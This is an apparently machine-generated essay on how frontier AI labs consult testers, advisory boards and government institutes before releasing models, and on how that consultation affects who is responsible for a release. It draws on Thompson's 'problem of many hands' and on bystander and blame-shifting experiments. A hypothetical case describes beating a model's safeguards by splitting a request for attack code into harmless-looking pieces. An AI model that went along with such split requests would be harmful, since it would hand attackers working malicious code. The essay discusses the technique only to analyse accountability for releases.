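# Consultation and responsibility for release decisions at frontier AI labs

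## Who decides to release a frontier model, and who is consulted first?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable AI models, and each company decides for itself when to release them. Before a release, they usually consult outsiders, including hired testers, advisory boards, government institutes and, more rarely, the public. Consultation can make it clearer who answers for a release, because advice on the record gives the decision-maker something to respond to. It can also cause what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to feel or bear less responsibility when others share the decision.

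OpenAI involved outsiders at several points in its release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On August 7, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model and was therefore pausing work and slowing the model down. "Critical" is the higher of OpenAI's two danger levels, reserved for capabilities that could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm. Before the launch, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations on testing the model. It also wrote that, at first, only a group of testers would get Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

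OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after Constantin's report. It also published a system card, a document that reports a model's tests and known risks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has sections on outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator. In the overview, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and announced the launch with the words "Today, we are releasing GPT-6 Astra". That "we" could mean the engineers, the safety staff, the chief executive or the board.

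A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses "frontier AI" more loosely, for general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. The narrower sense suits release decisions better, because a model well behind the frontier gives its users little that they could not already get elsewhere.

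A release decision is the choice to make a model available outside the lab, to all users or a limited group, or to hold it back. OpenAI made at least two such decisions for Astra, one about the model and one about its strongest cyber functions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on November 30, 2026 that news reports described differently. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that he announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay in training. Those would be different decisions, because a release pause keeps a finished model inside the company, while a training delay postpones the model itself.

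In this report, consultation means seeking the views or test results of people who don't have the power to decide. Approval is a step at which someone other than the decision-maker can stop the release.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a criminal uses a new model to shut down a hospital's computers a few weeks after the model is released. People who ask who is responsible may mean any of five things.

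When a criminal uses a released model to attack a hospital's computers, people who ask who is responsible may want to know who caused the outcome. The criminal did, and in a weaker sense so did the lab, the tester who missed the flaw and the hospital that put off its software updates. People may also want to know who feels responsible, and a tester with no say over the release may feel guilty while the executive who ordered it does not. Or they may mean who gets the blame, which depends on how other people react, fairly or not. Being responsible can also mean having to explain the decision to someone entitled to an explanation. Finally, it can mean legal liability, where a court can order payment or impose a penalty, possibly on the company alone and not its employees.

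Consultation can change one kind of responsibility without changing the others. If a government tester finds no problems, an executive may feel less responsible for a release but still have to explain the same things. If an outside tester's written warning turns out to be right, it may greatly increase the blame for the release without changing what caused the harm. Evidence about one kind of responsibility therefore isn't, by itself, evidence about another. For example, an experiment showing that people feel less responsible when they decide in groups doesn't establish who has to explain the group's decision afterwards.

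### From accountability to three tests

A lab can write a duty to explain into its procedures more easily than it can the other meanings of responsibility. Scholars of government call this duty accountability when the explanation goes to someone with power to react. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gives a definition that many of them use. It describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences must be possible but need not follow every time. The forum might be a board of directors, a court, a regulator or a parliament.

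Three tests for a release decision come out of this definition.

- Does the lab name the decision-maker, at least by office?
- Must that person answer the advice with reasons?
- Do consequences reach that person?

Each test is slightly narrower than the part of Bovens's definition it is based on. One requires an individual to answer for the decision, because the concern about diffusion of responsibility is about individuals, and a company can apologise, pay and carry on while the person who made the choice never has to account for it. Bovens allows the actor to be an organisation, so one could instead hold that it is enough for OpenAI or Google to answer as a company. The test about reasons covers only advice, because that is what consultation adds, whereas Bovens's definition covers conduct in general. A chief executive who may ignore a tester's report without giving reasons owes no more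 explanation than one who never asked for it.

Consultation concentrates responsibility when it makes the answers to these three questions clearer, and dilutes it when it makes them less clear.

### How the decision travels through three labs

A lab's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for, what safeguards it requires and who decides, is the place to look for a named decision-maker. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a deployment.

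Such conditions rarely settle a case on their own. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bars the release of a model at the lower danger level, "High", until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model at the higher level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. Someone has to judge whether the risk is sufficiently small, because no instrument can measure that.

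At OpenAI, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. The group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI says can range from approving deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protection. This is consultation in the sense used here, because the recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which can accept or reject it. An appendix to the Preparedness Framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties that called the framework the foundation of its approach, so the 2025 decision process was apparently still in force when Astra came out. On paper, then, the "we" of the Astra launch was either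 the chief executive or a designee, and an outsider can't be sure which.

Anthropic's chain is longer, and its policy describes it in more detail. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. It centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months and which has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Staff experts draft the report, other staff criticise it, and the company will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff designated to carry out the policy. These two make the final decision on the risk assessment and on any deployment plans that depend on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body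 of trustees separate from management. A director can therefore compare the staff's objections with what the two officers did about them, which helps with the test about reasons.

The board and the trust are normally only informed of the report, but they must approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add comparatively little to dangers that other companies' models create anyway. A veto is sensible here, since any lab in a race can make that argument about its rivals. But whether marginal risk plays a "major role" in a given case is a judgement call, and the policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people the veto would constrain.

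Not every new model comes with a Risk Report, so between reports a release may rest on a system card and, if the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, a separate risk analysis, though the officer's duties do include approving "relevant" deployment decisions. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their comments ordinarily come after the two officers' decision. Anthropic says it will try to schedule the outside review before the board's. It requires a full external review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research to a high degree and the public version omits important information. The trust can also request one, and since April 2026 it has had to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the list of changes in Anthropic (2026).

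Anthropic's policy now fixes less in advance, so more depends on the two people who sign off, and it matters more that the policy identifies them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it kept firm promises to delay only for certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead.

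Of the three, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes it hardest to identify the person responsible for a release decision. Version 3.0, from September 2025, uses Critical Capability Levels. As quoted by METR, these are levels at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes countermeasures. Before a model that has reached such a level goes on general release, a governance body within the company must decide that its safety case, the written argument that the risk is acceptable, is adequate. The February 2025 version listed three internal councils, joined by "and/or", as examples of such bodies. These committees may work well, but a reader can't tell which of them had the final say on a particular model, or who in it would have to explain the decision.

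*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve AI companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that most of the frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a right of veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework. They also measure only what companies have written down, so a lab with a firm but unwritten chain of command would score poorly. However, outsiders trying to hold a lab accountable have to rely mostly on those written commitments.

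### Who gets consulted, and how

All three labs ordinarily make the release decision internally. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies with a stake in a release should not be the only judges of what is safe enough, just as food and drug makers are not, and that independent bodies should help set the risk thresholds as well as test against them. Anthropic partly agrees, saying in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. But it wants such a regime to cover all the relevant developers, and until then it keeps the decision. The two sides disagree about what a lab should give up before its competitors have to.

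Until such a regime exists, outsiders take part mostly through consultation, which takes four forms. External red teams try to make a model fail or cause harm so that the lab learns of its flaws before release. Third-party evaluators are organisations that measure a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, and the table groups them with red teams because labs use both in much the same way. The main government institutes are UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and is now CAISSI. The table's entries describe the usual pattern, and individual labs depart from it.

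| Form | Who takes part | What they see | When the lab asks | What they produce | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External red teams and third-party evaluators | Specialists whom the lab hires or invites | The model before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Usually late in development | Reports of failures, test results, often a passage in the system card | No |
| Advisory boards | Outside experts whom the lab appoints | Briefings and documents that the lab selects | At regular meetings or before a major decision | Advice, mostly unpublished | No, unless the lab's rules also give them a vote |
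| Government institutes | Staff of bodies such as UK AISI and CAISSI | The model, on terms agreed with the lab | Before release, sometimes again afterwards | Findings for the lab, at times a public summary | Not by testing; that would take a separate legal power |
| Public comment | Anyone who responds | A draft policy or a list of questions, seldom the model | While the lab drafts a policy, seldom before a particular release | Written comments or survey answers | No |

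*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports that the company has begun working with some evaluators in this way, and he wants legislation to require them. An embedded evaluator could follow a release decision as it forms and hear staff objections that a visiting tester with a few weeks' use of the model would not. This access makes it harder for a decision-maker to claim ignorance of a problem, but it does not give the evaluator power to halt the release.

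## Does taking advice reduce the decision-maker's moral responsibility?

When a chief executive consults ten outsiders before releasing a model, ten more people have had a part in the release. If something goes badly wrong, most of them can truthfully say that their part was small, and the chief executive can say that ten experts were involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

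Thompson rejects the simple solution of blaming whoever is in charge, partly because it is too easy on leaders. A political leader who "takes responsibility" for a failure usually suffers little for it, and people then often stop looking for anyone else to blame (*Responsibility for Failures of Government*, 2014). Blaming the leader can also be unfair, because the leader may have had no way to prevent what a subordinate did. This second objection is weaker for release decisions than for most government failures, since the chief executive at labs like OpenAI and Anthropic normally makes the decision or shares in it.

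The opposite solution is to blame the organisation and nobody in it. This treats all the members as equally to blame or equally blameless, whatever each one did. Thompson's example is the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have destroyed the commission. Its report attributed much of the failure to a lack of imagination, and anyone who wanted to redesign the agencies couldn't learn from it which officials had failed to share information. Thompson accepts fining or suing organisations, but thinks individuals should be held responsible too.

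Thompson holds a person responsible for an outcome if that person helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. To apply this test in large organisations, Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Even if nobody at an oil company caused "the environmental harm" from a spill, somebody may be responsible for skipping the usual safety precautions at the well. Likewise, even if nobody at a lab caused an attack on a hospital, somebody may be responsible for deciding to release the model with a safeguard that testers had already got around.

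Even then, Thompson accepts that the harm an organisation does can exceed all the fault one can find in its members. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart use such cases to define the problem of many hands. According to a review of their book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem arises when one can reasonably hold the group morally responsible but none of the individuals. This definition is stricter than Thompson's, since he is mostly worried that the responsible people are hard to identify.

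Consultation should make it easier to identify who is responsible for a bad release, because a tester's dated report shows who knew what. But it could also lead to a bad release for which no individual is at fault. If a competent tester reasonably misses a flaw and an executive reasonably trusts the tester, the lab releases a dangerous model even though neither person has done anything wrong.

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, including the problem of many hands. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), with Nissenbaum as a co-author, list the other three as treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. Consultation involves more people in the decision, but it should make it harder to treat bugs as unavoidable or blame the computer. A company can hardly call a failure unavoidable,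 or blame the model for it, if a tester demonstrated it before the release. Ownership without liability remains a barrier because advice doesn't change who is liable.

Involving more people isn't always a problem. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* attributes the diffusion of responsibility in AI to a lack of clear lines of accountability among the engineers, executives, regulators and others involved. Thompson's remedy is to add overseers whose specific job is to watch how an organisation works and get its faults corrected. Thompson admits that these overseers need independence and inside knowledge, and that inside knowledge often comes from friendships with the people they oversee. Evaluators who work inside a lab would face the same difficulty.

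### When does an adviser share responsibility?

*The Responsibility of Advisers* (Thompson, 2004) contrasts the modern assumption that advisers to government officials bear no responsibility for what the officials do with honest advice with the treatment of a Chinese emperor's ministers, who could reportedly expect mutilation or a vat of brine when his decisions went wrong. Thompson, who had taken up the subject in a 1983 article, "Ascribing Responsibility to Advisers in Government", criticises three arguments for the modern assumption, based on cause, intention and role. Thompson thinks each of these matters, but none can settle the question alone.

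According to the argument from cause, a lab's outside tester doesn't cause the harm from a release, because the chief executive's free choice comes between the test report and the harm. But people often influence one another's free choices and can deserve blame for it. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that someone who causes another person's action by intentionally creating the conditions for it can be fully, though not necessarily solely, blameworthy for it. That might describe an adviser who wrote a reassuring report to push a release through, but it would not describe a tester who honestly reported the results, even if they tipped the decision.

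A tester's lack of harmful intent is a weak defense, because nearly everyone at the lab, including the chief executive, could say the same, however careless they were. The tester's assigned role is a better defense. If a lab hires someone to test for biological risks, it can't expect that person to examine the model's hacking capabilities as well. But this is a poor excuse for a tester who comes across a serious hacking risk and doesn't mention it.

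Testers may also say that if they had turned the work down, the lab would have hired somebody else. Thompson's answer to this kind of excuse is that every replacement could use it too, so nobody would be responsible. The same answer applies to a lab that excuses a release by saying that a rival would have released a similar model anyway. *Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion about accomplices to crimes, whose help often makes no difference to whether the crime happens. Kutz argues that it is enough for complicity that the help could have made a difference.

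If testers have to answer for releases they can't stop, the good ones may refuse the work and the rest may hedge every sentence. Thompson's view that responsibility comes in degrees partly answers this objection. As Dobel (1988) summarises it in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, people who fight a policy are less responsible for it than those who push it, and people with more knowledge, access or resources are more responsible than those with less. A tester who had two weeks with the model and reported honestly would therefore bear little responsibility. However, the same principle gives testers a reason to warn about everything. Thompson also discussed only one kind of adviser and doubted that a single theory would fit every kind, so a hired tester, a member of an advisory board and a civil servant may well have different obligations.

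### Is responsibility a fixed sum?

A tester's share of responsibility for a release need not reduce the chief executive's. Compensation is different because it divides a fixed total. If an attack costs a hospital $10 million, every dollar the tester pays is a dollar the lab doesn't have to. But Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, says that one official can be more responsible than another without their degrees of fault matching shares of compensation.

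If moral responsibility were a fixed sum split equally among everyone involved, as compensation can be, a chief executive with one adviser would bear half of it and one with 99 advisers would bear one per cent, even if both made the same decision with the same knowledge. *Who Is Responsible*, an article from Indiana University's philosophy department, describes two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Each is fully responsible, because otherwise anyone could escape blame for a crime by recruiting one more accomplice than it needed. Responsibility can't be a fixed sum, since the assassins' shares add up to more than one whole and the shares in the cases that van de Poel and his co-authors describe add up to nothing.

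A defender of the fixed sum could change the story so that it takes both bullets to kill the victim. Each assassin is then plausibly somewhat less responsible than a lone killer, because each did only part of the killing. But the same would be true if the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident, so the reduction doesn't come from the other assassin's guilt.

The two-bullet case resembles approval more than consultation. The chief executive's decision is enough to release a model if a tester only gives advice, but not if a board must also approve. The case for assigning the chief executive a smaller share of moral responsibility is therefore stronger when someone else has a veto. This complicates the argument that vetoes strengthen accountability, although a veto does make someone else answerable for the release too.

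Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) found in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* that people punish individuals less for harm done in a group than for harm done alone. But the punishment people choose may differ from what someone deserves.

### One release, four kinds of advice

Suppose a lab is about to release a model whose safeguards have a flaw. A user can get the model to write working attack code by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. The chief executive releases the model, and a month later a criminal uses this trick to shut down a hospital's computers.

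The flaw, the release and the harm are the same in four versions of the story, which differ only in the advice.

- The tester finds the flaw and warns the chief executive in writing.
- The tester does competent work, misses the flaw and approves of the release.
- The tester finds the flaw and says nothing.
- The lab never asks a tester.

A chief executive who has received the warning can't plead ignorance. Without the warning, he or she could at least have argued that nobody had thought of the trick. Here the advice made the chief executive more responsible, even though it involved another person in the decision.

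This tester gave a specific warning by demonstrating a particular trick. Vague warnings are easier to give, and they remove ignorance only of what they describe. A tester who lists 200 possible dangers will be right about something, and a chief executive who waited until all 200 were resolved would never release anything.

Going ahead might still have been the right decision, for example if the model helped hospitals close many more security holes than it opened. Someone can be responsible for a harm without deserving blame for it. But the chief executive still owes an explanation. In *Restoring Responsibility*, Thompson asks people who exercise power in institutions to acknowledge their part in a decision and to justify it. When there is a written warning, everyone can see what the justification has to address.

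The tester who gave the warning bears little, but perhaps some, responsibility for the harm. According to Dobel, Thompson thinks that people who know of a wrong but can't stop it should try to persuade others to change it. A one-line warning in an appendix might not count as an attempt to persuade.

If the tester approves the release, the chief executive has a real excuse, because he or she didn't know about the flaw and took sensible steps to find out. The excuse holds only if the tester is competent, the test covers this kind of attack, and the chief executive believes the result and has no good reason to doubt it.

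Even then it is only a partial excuse. For Thompson, it is enough that an executive knew mistakes of that kind were likely, even without foreseeing the exact one, and anyone who runs a frontier lab should know that short tests miss things. A chief executive who allowed only five days for testing also helped to cause the ignorance. Dobel recounts Thompson's judgment of Abe Beame, mayor of New York during its 1970s fiscal crisis. Thompson thought Beame wasn't really to blame for the measures he had to take as mayor, but deserved much of the blame for the accounting practices that led to the crisis, because he had earlier been the city's budget director and controller. Similarly, a chief executive who cites deadline pressure as an excuse may have set the deadline.

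Relying on a tester's advice can excuse a chief executive only if the reliance is sincere, which rules out shopping around for a lenient tester. A critic might argue that reliance should never excuse chief executives, because they pick the tester, set the terms and gain from the release. But that rule would be unfair to careful executives, since nobody can personally repeat every test. Courts have their own rules about relying on experts, which may differ from the moral ones.

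The tester who finds the flaw and says nothing is heavily responsible, because omissions count as causes on Thompson's account and a warning would have taken little effort. The chief executive has a weaker excuse than if the tester had approved. Silence may mean that the tester found nothing or ran out of time, so a careful executive would ask. Even if the chief executive would have ignored a warning, the tester couldn't have been sure of that, and on Kutz's view of complicity it is enough that speaking up could have mattered.

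If the lab never asks a tester, no adviser shares the responsibility, and the chief executive's ignorance is a poor excuse. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and not asking is at least negligent when other labs routinely use outside testers. The chief executive is still responsible for choosing the release that led to the harm, despite the best available defence, which is that asking might have changed nothing because a competent tester could have missed the flaw. Not asking matters because an honest attempt to find out would have provided an excuse.

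If releasing a model after a warning is morally worse than releasing it in careless ignorance, executives have a reason to consult only when they expect good news. Thompson's rule about deliberate ignorance removes much of this incentive, because an executive who avoids asking for fear of a warning already suspects that something is wrong.

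## What do experiments show about shared decisions, blame and effort?

A chief executive who consults others about a release may feel less responsible for it, and other people may blame him or her less, even if consulting doesn't change the chief executive's moral responsibility. Psychologists and economists have studied such effects since the 1960s. They have also tested whether people behave worse when they share a decision, and whether they check less carefully when somebody else is checking too. Most of the experiments involve people who act side by side, vote together or hand a decision to someone else. Consultation is somewhat different, because a chief executive who consults still makes the decision.

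### Do people feel less responsible when others are involved?

Darley and Latané ran the experiment in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) to explain why 38 people had reportedly watched a murder in New York without helping. The newspaper report later proved wrong. They put each student alone in a small room, supposedly to discuss college life with other students over an intercom, but the other voices were recordings. In one recording, a young man mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help. Some students thought that only they could hear him, and others thought that one or four more people were listening. The students could not tell what any other listeners were doing.

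The main comparison covered 52 women. Of the 13 who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the man's voice cut out, compared with 62% of the 26 who thought there was one other listener and 31% of the 13 who thought there were four others. The average response time was 52 seconds in the first group, 93 in the second and 166 in the third.

Darley and Latané attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, but they measured how fast people acted and only inferred how responsible they felt. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Students in the larger groups said afterwards that they had been aware of the other listeners but that this hadn't affected what they did. If executives are no better at recognizing what influences them, asking a chief executive whether consulting ten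 advisers made them feel less responsible won't reveal much.

The man's chances of getting help hardly changed, because the larger number of listeners almost exactly made up for each one being less likely to help. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, at least one helps with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, a formula Darley and Latané used to work out what would happen in real groups. With the percentages above, it gives 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. Help came later with five listeners, though. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had acted, while nobody in the five-listener condition had.

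Bystanders look better outside the laboratory. Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera footage of public violence in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. According to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology*, a review of research that uses such recordings, bystanders intervened in just over 90% of the incidents. That figure counts incidents in which at least one person stepped in, so it could occur even if each of ten bystanders independently had only a 0.21 probability of doing so. A meta-analysis described in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* challenges Darley and Latané more directly. It found that the bystander effect doesn't hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, and that the presence of others can even make people more likely to help. But people at a street fight can see the danger and who is already dealing with it. A tester who half suspects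 a flaw in an unreleased model, and doesn't know what the other testers have reported, is more like the student with the headphones in Darley and Latané's experiment.

In *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, El Zein and Bahrami (2020) asked whether people join groups to protect themselves from regret. They ran the same game online with 125 people and then with 496. In each of 48 rounds, a participant chose whether to play alone or as one of five voters, picked one of two lotteries, and then saw what both had paid. People who had just lost while playing alone were more likely to switch to voting. Participants' choices depended less on the lotteries' expected value and on how much they stood to regret when they voted than when they played alone.

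This evidence about felt responsibility is indirect, because participants didn't rate how responsible they felt. About half of them chose the same option, either playing alone or voting, more than 90% of the time, whatever the results. El Zein and Bahrami also acknowledge that people who ignore expected value may just be making less effort. But they cite earlier experiments in which people rated themselves as less responsible for lottery choices they had made with others, and felt less regret about them.

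One experimental result supports sharing decisions. Losing alone made people choose worse in the next round, but losing as part of a majority did not. Someone who has just made a serious mistake alone may be too rattled to judge the next case well.

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, studied something closer to consultation, because participants kept the decision. They gave participants a low, medium or high level of training in a task where some judgements mattered more than others, then stopped giving feedback and offered advice. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to turn down help completely. According to the abstract, experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as sharing responsibility when a mistake would have serious consequences.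 The participants could equally have been prudent, since a second opinion is worth more when more is at stake. A chief executive who consults ten experts about a dangerous model and none about a minor update would fit either explanation.

### Who gets the blame?

Experimenters can measure blame more easily than feelings, because they can let people pay to punish each other. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had 920 students in Zurich play for money, mostly in one-off games with four players. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, with five for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for the first and second players and one each for the other two. In some versions, the first player could instead let the second player choose. In some versions, one of the two players disadvantaged by the unfair split could also give up a point to take up to seven points away from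 the others.

A first player who chose the unfair division lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If the first player delegated and the second player chose the same division, the first player lost only 1.31 points and the second lost 3.96. First players seem to have anticipated this, since 56% of them delegated when somebody could punish, compared with only 17% when nobody could. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for dividing fairly and 4.73 for dividing unfairly.

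Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that companies sometimes hire management consultants for the same reason, but in their game the second player made the whole decision instead of giving advice. In another version, the first player could delegate only to a die that chose the unfair division 40% of the time. After an unfair roll, the first player lost 2.98 points, well below the 4.64 lost for choosing unfairly in person. So people can avoid some blame by delegating a decision even to something that can't be blamed.

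They also propose measuring each person's responsibility by how much that person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome, as a share of the total increase. In the main game, based on people's actual choices, the chance of an unfair division was about 39% before anyone moved, 40% once the first player delegated, and 100% when the second player then chose unfairly. The first player therefore contributed about one of the 61 percentage points, or less than 2% of the responsibility. The punishers were harsher on the first player, who lost about a quarter of the points they took from the two players. They may have expected different behaviour, though, and the measure depends on their expectations. Overall, it predicted punishment better than measures of outcomes or intentions did.

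On this measure, a tester's approval counts for a great deal if the chief executive was about to cancel the release, but for almost nothing if the model was going to be released anyway.

People can also escape some blame by acting through an intermediary, even when nobody else can be punished. In Coffman (2011), as Bartling and Fischbacher describe it, one player could either divide $10 with a recipient or take some or all of it from an intermediary, who had to share whatever was left with the recipient. An observer could punish only the first player. Observers punished first players less for taking all $10 from the intermediary than for keeping it from the recipient directly, although the recipient got nothing in both cases.

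In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) gave an intermediary a choice between two unfair outcomes, so delegating ruled out a fair one. People who acted selfishly through this intermediary still received less punishment, and earned more, than those who acted selfishly themselves. The intermediaries received more punishment than when the other player chose directly, even though they couldn't make the outcome fair. Intermediaries who only triggered a random draw between the two outcomes did not receive this extra punishment.

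Of the experiments on blame, this one is the most worrying for outside testers, who can't stop a release either. A tester might take some of the blame for a release just by making a visible choice, such as signing a favourable summary. Handing over only the numbers may be safer.

Keshmirian and colleagues found that participants punished group members more lightly than people who acted alone when the harm was accidental, but not when it was attempted. Labs rarely intend the harm their models do, so most bad releases fall into the accidental category.

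Involving someone else can backfire, however. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott compared decision-makers who announced an unfair division of money themselves with others who used a spokesperson. When it was possible to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson made the announcement. Garofalo and Rott attribute the increase to how the spokespersons delivered the message. A lab that sends an outside expert to defend an unpopular release might likewise increase the blame on both itself and the expert.

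### Do people behave worse when they share a decision?

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) let people divide money with a recipient either directly or through an agent. Recipients did worse when agents were available. In Bartling and Fischbacher's summary of the explanation, the person who delegates feels less responsible, and the agent feels they are just carrying out orders. The recipient can therefore lose even if neither is unusually greedy. The same could happen at a lab if the chief executive assumes the testers would have objected to anything truly dangerous, while the testers assume that weighing the danger is the chief executive's job.

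Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) examined a different excuse, that one's own choice probably won't matter. Participants could take money or give it up to save a mouse that would otherwise die. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money. More people took the money in the groups, largely because they doubted that their own choice would make the difference.

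An adviser without a veto is in a similar position to a member of such a group, because the release may go ahead whatever the adviser says. A chief executive who alone decides on the release can't use this excuse. If the mouse experiment carries over to release decisions, consultation should affect the advisers' behaviour more than the chief executive's, and a committee that votes should be a bigger problem than one person with many advisers.

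### Can students stand in for chief executives?

In the Zurich games, a point was worth about $2.40, so the first player could gain about $22 from an unfair division. The lottery players in El Zein and Bahrami's first experiment earned $3 each. All of these players dealt with strangers, for about an hour at most. A chief executive has a career and a company at stake, chooses many of the advisers, and will meet them again.

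It isn't clear whether these differences make people more or less likely to avoid responsibility. Someone who might enable a serious attack may feel more responsible than a student with $22, but also has far more reason to seek protection from blame. Experience doesn't necessarily make people less likely to shift responsibility. When Bartling and Fischbacher had 96 students play the game ten times, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and the punishers did not learn to blame the delegators more.

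The punishers in the games knew exactly who had delegated and who had chosen, and they still punished the delegators leniently. Outsiders judging a lab often don't know this. Naming the decision-maker would tell them whom to ask, but the Zurich results are a reason to doubt that it would be enough to make them blame that person.

Experiments like these can show that people react and in which direction, but they are a poor guide to the size of the reaction. The 4.27 and 1.31 points, for example, don't show that a chief executive who delegates a release avoids two-thirds of the blame. On effort, at least, there is evidence from professionals doing something close to their normal work.

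### Can more reviewers make a release less safe?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. First, an extra component can introduce a fault that disables the whole system. An extra aircraft engine could catch fire, and an extra guard could be working for the terrorists. Second, people do less when they think that others will do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. Third, people who feel safer may take bigger risks, which he calls overcompensation.

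Each additional tester at a lab is another person who could leak the model, and may work less hard because others are testing too. Managers may also approve a riskier or faster release because so many people have looked at it.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's reasons in a computer simulation of a guard force, and the results supported two of them. In the earlier conference version, Ghaffarzadegan found that infiltration by insiders could make security fall as the force grew, and that shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, and some of Sagan's critics think he exaggerated the dangers of redundancy.

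Three reviewers who each relax because of the other two can be less likely to catch a flaw than one careful reviewer. Suppose one careful reviewer catches a certain flaw with probability 0.80. If three equally careful reviewers work independently, all of them miss it with probability 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008, so the chance that at least one catches it is 0.992. If each relaxes and catches the flaw with probability only 0.40, all three miss it with probability 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.216. The chance of catching it is then 0.784, slightly lower than with one careful reviewer.

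The break-even point is the value of *p* at which 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.80, so (1 − *p*)³ = 0.20 and *p* is about 0.415. Each of the three reviewers' chance of finding the flaw can therefore fall by nearly half, from 0.80, before the lab would have done better with one careful reviewer. The break-even point is about 0.553 for two reviewers and about 0.149 for ten. So if reviewers make their mistakes independently, adding more of them is unlikely to leave the lab worse off, even if each becomes much less careful.

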